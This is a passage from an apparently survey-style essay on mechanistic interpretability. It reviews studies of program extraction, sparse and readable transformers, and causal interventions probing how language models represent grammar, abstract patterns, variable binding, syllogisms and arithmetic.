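| Intervention | Extra words in the input, first layer only | Programs replace attention inside the model | Ablation finds the activations and supplies the cases to predict |
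| What remains neural | The features themselves, MLP blocks and links between layers | Values, MLP blocks and the remaining heads | How the activation arises and how later layers use it |

For "The keys next to the counter", these methods might give us a rule that some feature is active when "counter" follows a plural noun, a program in which "counter" attends to the first noun, and an MLP output that, when replaced, changes "are" to "is" if the subject is plural. Together, these results wouldn't show that the model follows the rule "agree with the subject". We would still have to show that the attention head activates the feature, that the MLP block reads it, and that the feature represents grammatical number rather than particular nouns. The extracted rules are best treated as a source of hypotheses for the tests in the previous two sections, and they save researchers from guessing which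 variables to look for.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an attempt to recover a complete RASP-like program from a trained transformer. The method often finds a short program, but it was tested on small GPT-2-style models trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, where such a program is likely to exist.

### Models built to be readable

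Another option is to restrict the model during training so that there is less to extract. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a transformer that converts directly into Python. Its residual stream consists of separate named variables, and each component writes its output to a new one. Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value, and uses a learned table to decide which key matches each query. It then attends only to the closest match. The MLP blocks are lookup tables, and an extra kind of head can count matches.

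Gradient descent can't adjust yes-or-no choices directly, so during training the model uses weighted mixtures of the options, which gradually sharpen until only one option remains. The resulting program computes exactly what the final model computes. Friedman, Wettig and Chen report that models trained this way perform about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting and recognising names in text.

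Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) report less favourable results in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained such models on nine algorithmic tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. For addition, the best model from their main search got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of complete answers. The sharpening can also reduce accuracy. At one point during training, an addition model got 90.50% of answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right.

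Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find and fix an error. One program had to replace each number in a list with how often it occurs. It got every test example right, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted correctly but could not output "7" because no training example had that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven numbers drawn from a set of six. This result does not extend to longer lists.

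A program's overall method can remain unclear even when each line is readable, as another case shows. The task was to list numbers from most to least frequent, so 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 should give 4, 3, 1. The program gave 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but its last step adds up learned weights for each possible answer. Before the count was added, 3 narrowly led 4 for second place, by 15.894 to 15.797. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, which put 4 ahead. Lee and colleagues could trace the error to these two weights, but the code does not show why they have those values. They say that they did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

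In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary transformer design but removed most of its connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

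In the circuit for quotation marks, one channel of the first MLP block is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, each a single weight. Gao and colleagues checked circuits by ablation. The model could still do the tasks when they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, but did badly when they ablated only the circuit.

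Researchers have also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. A longer list should therefore weaken the signal, and the model did start to close nested lists incorrectly when they were long. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the original examples, because the error would have been hard to predict without knowing the mechanism.

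Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. To apply the method to an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's channel for quotation marks then changed the ordinary model's output, but they describe these results as preliminary.

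Yang argues that making a whole language model readable, with a single meaning for every direction in its representation space, would waste most of its capacity. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, and language models seem to use these to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. Yang therefore proposes neuro-symbolic models that are readable only at certain checkpoints, where the computation has to pass through a symbolic value with a fixed meaning. For example, a model that handles refund requests might have a checkpoint for the refund amount, which a person could inspect or change before the model acts.

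This position paper presents no new model or experiments. Its main example of an existing system is NLProlog, which answers questions through readable proof steps but uses a neural network to judge whether two terms are similar enough to match. Yang acknowledges that such systems work only in narrow domains. Extending them would require a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, which the Cyc project has worked toward since the 1980s but not achieved. It would also require a general way to connect the symbolic and neural parts, and a principle for deciding which knowledge belongs in each part.

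Yang's definition requires that changing a checkpoint changes the later computation "by construction". This may not hold if the network that writes the reply also receives the customer's original message, because it may use the amount from that message instead of the one at the checkpoint. Researchers would have to prevent this or test for it by changing the amount at the checkpoint and seeing whether the reply changes to match.

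## What these methods have found: rules or collections of heuristics

A model that always picks the right verb form might follow a rule with one variable for the subject's number. It might also rely on many narrow heuristics, such as one for "keys", one for nouns after "the" and one for short sentences, which together happen to cover the test set. Interventions can help distinguish these explanations, because changing a single general variable should have the predicted effect with new words and in new constructions, whereas changing one heuristic should affect only the inputs it covers. By this test, researchers have good evidence that language models contain some general variables, but much less evidence for complete rules.

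### Shared variables in grammar

For filler-gap sentences such as "What did the teacher like", a compact rule needs a variable for whether the sentence contains a filler that still lacks a gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* used DAS to look for such a variable in Pythia-6.9B. The study covered seven constructions, learning directions on individual ones and testing whether swaps along them also worked in others. It found a shared but uneven representation. Desai and Nair (2026) report in *Filling in the Mechanisms* that directions transferred mainly from frequent constructions, such as questions, to rare ones, such as topicalisation. Swaps also had stronger effects when the sentences matched in animacy.

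The animacy effect is evidence against a fully general variable, because a filler needs a gap whether or not it refers to a person. The study's DAS scores may also be too high, because it reused some output words in testing. But Kumon and Yanaka's patching maps, which involve no training, also suggest that filler-gap constructions share heads. The two results together are more convincing than the DAS scores alone.

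Desai and Nair ran a similar test on a model with the same design as GPT-2 Small. Its training text of about 100 million words was meant to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. They used the log-odds score described earlier and took the best layer at each position. The table shows the scores after 100 million tokens of training.

| Direction learned on | Tested on | Score |
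|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

If the logarithms are natural, even the lowest score, 6.21, means that the swap made the intended continuation about 500 times as likely relative to the other one. The model therefore seems to share something between the two constructions, although each direction works best on the construction that produced it. The rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse, contrary to what Desai and Nair expected. This difference disappeared in checkpoints trained on more data.

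They also conclude that the model needs far more input than a child. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months, but the score was only about 3 at 10 million tokens, the input of a child between two and five, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. As with Kumon and Yanaka's checkpoints, some of this increase may only reflect the model getting better at the task.

The experiment also lacks a wrong-rule control. In both constructions, the sentence without a filler continues with a pronoun such as "him", and the one with a filler ends in punctuation, so a direction that only made pronouns less likely would transfer between the constructions. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may affect their results. Reporting the probabilities of the pronoun and the punctuation mark separately would help show whether the direction only makes pronouns less likely.

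### Transfer between languages

A direction that works in another language is harder to explain by particular words. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this in fifteen languages, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied three phenomena:

- number agreement, as in "The men near the cabinet" followed by "are"
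- the gender of pronouns, as in "Mary lied because" followed by "she"
- filler-gap dependencies, as in "I know what she saw" followed by a full stop

Not every language has all three, but seven languages appear in every comparison. The researchers used DAS to learn a single direction for each language, layer and position, and tested it on the other languages. For example, a direction learned from "man" and "men" should change an Italian verb from "è" to "sono".

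They compared the results with three controls. In the first, the random-label control, they applied the learned direction to the same kind of sentence but measured its effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The men beside the car". The second tested each direction on the other two phenomena, and the third tested it on new output words that do fit the grammar. Transfer between languages was higher than in the first two controls at every position in all four models. The new output words gave similar results for number and filler-gap sentences, but no suitable words existed in all the languages for pronoun gender.

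These controls make it unlikely that the directions simply disrupt the model or, for number and filler-gap sentences, that they only promote the words used in training. The controls are less informative about parasite features, because Boguraev and colleagues applied existing directions to random labels. They didn't train new directions on a wrong rule to see whether those also transfer between languages.

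The pronoun result provides the least evidence about grammar. "Mary was powerful. James lied because she told him to" is acceptable English, so no rule requires the pronoun to match the nearest name. The direction might record the gender of the last person mentioned, which would help predict the pronoun but isn't grammatical agreement.

The subject comes first in all the number sentences, so "agree with the first noun" makes the same predictions as "agree with the subject". The experiment supports a number variable that several languages share, but it doesn't show how the model decides which noun sets that variable. Boguraev and colleagues make a related point about Arabic, which has a separate form for exactly two things. An English number direction might transfer less well to Arabic because of this form, but the lower score wouldn't reveal the extra category.

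Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at all nine positions tested, and in some agreement experiments this effect was slightly stronger in larger models. Language family predicted transfer less well, since languages from the same family didn't form clear clusters. The languages with a lot of transfer in both directions tended to be typical of the sample. The amount of training data in a language was only weakly related to its transfer for number and filler-gap sentences, but strongly related for pronouns (a correlation of 0.72). Each correlation covers at most 13 languages.

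Boguraev and colleagues argue that the directions can't just encode translations of particular words, because transfer depends on syntactic similarity. This argument is weak because their own measurements show that languages with similar syntax also share more tokens and related words, so directions that encode translations might follow the same pattern. The new output words and the transfer between languages with different scripts are better evidence. The gradual decline in transfer with distance suggests that the languages only partly share a variable.

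### Rules over arbitrary words

Agreement depends on familiar words, so a model may have learned it partly word by word. This is harder to do with a pattern of arbitrary words. For example, in the prompt "lamp river lamp, cloud spoon cloud, brick violin", the next word should be "brick", because the third word in each group repeats the first. This pattern is called ABA, and the one in "lamp river river" is called ABB.

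Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B completes such patterns. The model saw two complete groups of random words and then had to finish a third, which it did correctly 95% of the time. They propose three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each complete group with the words before it. They record whether it plays the role of A or B, largely independently of which word it is.
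2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back at these roles from the end of the prompt and predict the next role, which is A in the example.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished group, "brick", and copy it to the output.

To find the heads for the first two stages, they patched between prompts with different rules but the same right answer:

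| | Complete groups | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | lamp river lamp, cloud spoon cloud | brick violin | brick |
| Source | river lamp lamp, spoon cloud cloud | violin brick | brick |

If a head carries the finished answer, patching it changes nothing, because the answer is "brick" in both runs. If it carries the role, patching replaces A with B in the base run, and the model should answer "violin". Neither prompt has that answer, so this test can distinguish a variable from a copied result. Yang and colleagues found such effects in early layers at the last word of each complete group, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt.

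They found the retrieval heads with a pair that follows the same rule but has the last two words in the opposite order. The answers are then "brick" and "violin", so a head that only carries the finished answer would also pass this test. Attention patterns help distinguish the two kinds of head, because the retrieval heads attend to the word that the model is about to produce.

All of these patches copy whole head outputs from real runs, without a learned map, so overfitted directions and parasite features can't explain their effects. The removal experiments are a less demanding test. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only once almost all of the model's heads were gone. But these control heads were chosen for having little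 effect on this task, so randomly chosen heads would make a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues also call the high-scoring heads sufficient because patching them changes the answer as predicted. This shows that the heads can redirect the computation, but not that they could complete the pattern without the rest of the model.

The variables are not perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across prompts and found that roles explained most of the similarity, but outputs for the same word were also somewhat alike. They suggest this could help explain why a problem's content affects how well models reason about it.

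With only two patterns, a simpler description also fits. The middle-layer heads are largely the same ones that earlier researchers found to produce "function vectors", which represent the task shown in a prompt's examples. The heads' scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.82. The heads might therefore carry a label for one of two tasks, "repeat the first word" or "repeat the second", without continuing a sequence of variables. Longer patterns with more roles would help distinguish these descriptions, because the number of possible labels grows faster than the number of roles.

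### When models learn such variables

Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, with one complete group per prompt, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the other two types didn't appear. The later layers seemed to rotate the activations at the end of the prompt so that the output layer could decode the right word. The evidence for this rotation is weaker than the evidence for the heads because it comes from plots and probes rather than patching.

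To measure how much a model relied on a general variable, they averaged the activations at the third word separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between these averages to the model's activations on a new prompt and counted how often it gave the answer that the opposite rule requires, a share they call the flip rate. Both averages came from prompts with the same words in different orders, so the difference can't contain a particular answer. To produce the right word for a new prompt, the model has to combine the changed rule with the words in that prompt.

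The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 5% with 100 tokens | Close to 100% with 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

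The models with 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctely even though the intervention rarely changed their answers. Correct answers to new prompts are therefore poor evidence that a model uses a general variable when the words are familiar. When Li and Webb continued training these models well past this point, the intervention changed their answers much more often, so at least some of them later replaced a narrower solution with a general one.

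Li and Webb also trained models on words that always played one role, then reversed the roles in testing. A model that relies on each word's usual role should fail this test, and the models with 100 tokens did. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. The flip rate of 98% without bias suggests that those models had a large vocabulary, but it fell to almost zero with complete bias. If the same models passed the reversed test, they followed the rule on words in unfamiliar roles even though the intervention failed. Timing may explain this, because Li and Webb measured flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. A low flip rate may also mean that the averages failed to capture the variable.

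A network made only of MLP blocks, with no attention, also reached a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters more than network design, though they say they don't know how the MLP network implements the mechanism. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of how a network works inside, since a transformer with symbol abstraction heads and a network with no attention heads can get the same score.

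### Binding names to values

Many rules use several variables, so the model has to keep track of which value belongs to which variable. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". Feng and Steinhardt (2024) proposed that language models solve such tasks with binding IDs. The model adds one shared vector to "Alice" and "friendly" and another to "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the attribute with the same ID as "Bob".

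Li and Webb also trained networks on this task with arbitrary tokens as names and attributes. Swapping the IDs always changed the answer as predicted in both a transformer and an MLP network. This flip rate fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute and they reversed these roles in testing. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies.

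Binding IDs link a name directly to a value, but computer programs can also link one name to another. If a program sets a to 5, b to a, and c to b, then finding c takes three steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on such programs, with chains of up to four steps and some irrelevant assignments. The model first guessed numbers at random, then learned a shallow heuristic that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and only later learned to follow the chains. Their interventions suggest that the model stores values in the residual stream at particular positions, and that certain attention heads move them along the chain.

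This is some of the clearest evidence that a transformer can compute something like a program. Following a chain requires using the result of one lookup in the next, which a single label for the task couldn't provide. However, the model was trained only on these programs, so the study shows what transformers can learn, not what a model trained on ordinary text does when it reads code. A four-step chain also fits within the model's fixed number of layers, so we can't infer from this result what happens with much longer chains.

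### Fillers and roles in one vector

Binding IDs add a shared vector to items that belong together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* considers a more structured format, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. In this format, a "filler" is any piece of content, such as a word, and a "role" is its place in a structure, such as subject or object. "Filler" has a different meaning in filler-gap sentences.

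Suppose that the vector for "actor" is (1, 0) and the one for "chef" is (0, 1), and that the role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. To bind a word to a role, we multiply each entry of the word's vector by each entry of the role's vector, which gives a small grid. A sentence is the sum of its grids. If we leave out the verb, this gives

"The actor will see the chef": actor ⊗ subject + chef ⊗ object = [1 0 ; 0 1]

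"The chef will see the actor": chef ⊗ subject + actor ⊗ object = [0 1 ; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Simply adding the word vectors would give (1, 1) for both sentences and lose the difference between them. With these role vectors, the first column holds the subject and the second holds the object, so we can recover either word. The hypothesis is that a model's activation h has the same structure after a linear transformation:

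h = W · vec( Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ ) + b

where vec writes the grid as one long vector, and W and b are learned. This format has the parts of a symbolic structure, but every part is spread over the whole activation. That makes it a compromise between explicit symbols and an unstructured distributed code.

The study fitted this formula to sentences with the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". The formula explained over 90% of the variance in the outputs of three models that turn sentences into vectors. It explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the final-layer activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B at the full stop.

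The researchers tested whether the structure affects behaviour using the patching prompts described earlier, in which "the linguist will see the student" or "the actor will see the student" comes before an unfinished passive sentence. They took an activation from one prompt and added the difference that the formula predicts from replacing "linguist" with "actor" in the subject role, instead of copying an activation from the other run. The resulting maps were almost identical to those from ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

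This is good evidence that the subject makes a separate contribution to the activation, which we can change without recomputing the rest, but it is weaker evidence for fillers and roles in particular. The sentences in the study contain 82 different words, and each filler vector in the patching experiment had 128 dimensions. With more dimensions than words, the formula can give every combination of word and role its own unrelated vector. The vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could then have nothing in common, and a sum of separate features would fit equally well.

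A better test is to leave some combinations out of the training data, which the study did by never using certain nouns as subjects or certain others as objects. On sentences with the missing combinations, the formula still explained an average of 95% of the variance, compared with 97% on other new sentences. A list of unrelated vectors could not predict combinations missing from the training data. But each of these sentences also contains familiar combinations, which may account for much of the 95%. The study ran this test on sentence-embedding models and small recurrent networks, not on the three language models it patched.

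The researchers also assigned the roles by hand. In their first sentences, the subject is always the first noun and the person who does the seeing. Patching a prompt that begins with a passive sentence, such as "the student will be seen by the linguist", would separate these roles. If the same direction still changed "linguist", it would represent the person who acts, and if it changed "student", it would represent the grammatical subject or the first noun. Even then, the formula would describe only how the model stores a sentence, and we would still need a rule for how it uses the roles to choose the next word.

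### The syllogism circuit

Logical rules are supposed to work whatever the words mean. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, with prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as correct if it preferred "C" to "B", the middle term that links the premises. They patched prompts in which they had changed either the second "B" or all the letters, and found four stages:

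1. Early heads copy the pattern of the first premise, "All A are B", which favours "B".
2. Induction heads detect that "B" occurs twice.
3. Head 11.10 attends to the second "B" from the position of "C", and writes a signal there that lowers the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the preference shifts from "B" to "C".

To check the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages. Removing the circuit's heads steadily reduced the preference for "C", and keeping only those heads restored the model's original preference. The circuit also passed both tests when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is", so to this extent it does not depend on content.

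The circuit's computation looks more like "don't repeat the word that occurred twice" than like logic. It closely resembles the indirect object circuit, which removes the repeated name and outputs the other one. Kim and colleagues likewise describe it as a form of error correction and say it doesn't apply general logical principles. The task can't distinguish avoiding repetition from logical reasoning, because "all A are B" is also true, as the first premise states. A preference for "C" therefore shows that the model avoids repetition, but not that it understands what follows from the premises.

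Invalid arguments would make a better test. One example is "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". The only correct answer is "B", but "B" occurs twice, so a circuit that suppresses repeated terms should favour "C". Kim and colleagues extended their experiments to all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions, but valid forms can't show whether the model also draws conclusions that don't follow.

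The extension shows that the ability is narrow. GPT-2 Medium got at least 60% right on only four of the 15 forms, including the original one at 67%. All four use only "all" and "some", and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for each. On the ten forms with a negative premise, accuracy ranged from 4% to 59%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model strongly preferred the wrong term on several of these.

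Whether the premises are true also affects the result. Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, using either true premises or false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Removing the circuit reduced performance in both cases. Keeping only the circuit largely restored performance with true premises but not with false ones.

They suggest that other heads encode beliefs that interfere with the reasoning. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the other heads couldn't interfere after the researchers replaced their outputs with averages. If those heads mainly pushed the model towards the wrong answer, removing them should have helped. The interference may come from the circuit's own heads or from the MLP blocks, which were still active. Alternatively, the model may need additional heads to reach the right answer when the premises are false.

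A second experiment measured the influence of content more directly. In the pilot example, replacing "pilots" with another word shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". Such replacements changed the preference by 0.00 on average in prompts with letters, but in prompts with words they lowered it by 0.66, about three times its original size and enough to reverse it. The effect varied widely between prompts (the standard deviation was 1.27). This shows that the computation depends on content, although simple associations between words could produce the same result as beliefs.

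Accuracy on the same task varies widely among other models, and the larger Pythia model does worse than the smaller one:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The patching maps of the Pythia and Llama models in the table resembled those of GPT-2 Medium. In the Qwen models, the suppression happens at the final word instead of at "C". Pythia-1B got only 30% right with letters, so a similar map doesn't guarantee similar performance. The Qwen models come closest to ignoring content, but they still do worse with false premises than with letters.

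### Arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) tested whether several pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic with a compact rule like the one children learn at school. They located the components that matter for short arithmetic problems and then examined individual neurons. They found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. They sorted these neurons into types and found that an unordered combination of the types, which they call a "bag of heuristics", explained most of the models' accuracy.

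An invented example shows how a collection of heuristics could produce the right answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 80 to 89, and another raises the scores of all answers that end in 5. Only 85 gets both increases, so the model outputs 85, although neither neuron has added the two numbers and no component has carried a 1.

Two earlier results from newer models fit this account, though neither is decisive. Sovrano and colleagues extracted rules from Qwen2-7B that link single activations to particular groups of problems, but the rules don't show what the activations represent. The apparent carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B was probably spurious. This removes one piece of evidence that the model uses column addition, but it doesn't show that the model does something else.

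The line between a bag of heuristics and a rule is also less sharp than the name suggests. If the neurons in the example covered every range and every final digit equally well, we could describe them with a compact rule, though not the one taught in schools: estimate the size of the answer, work out its last digit, and combine the two. Gaps in that coverage would distinguish a bag of heuristics from a rule. If a model has no neuron for answers from 80 to 89, it should make mistakes only in that range. If it adds column by column but sometimes loses the carry, its mistakes should occur in problems with a carry, whatever the size of the answer. Researchers can therefore test both accounts by using the neurons they have found to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

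Experiments by Li and Webb suggest one reason why a pretrained model might learn heuristics instead of a general rule. Their networks learned a general variable only when the training data was too diverse for narrower solutions, or after very long training. Ordinary text contains many small, familiar sums, so heuristics may work well enough there. Researchers could test this explanation by training otherwise identical models on arithmetic data with more or less variety and comparing the resulting neurons.
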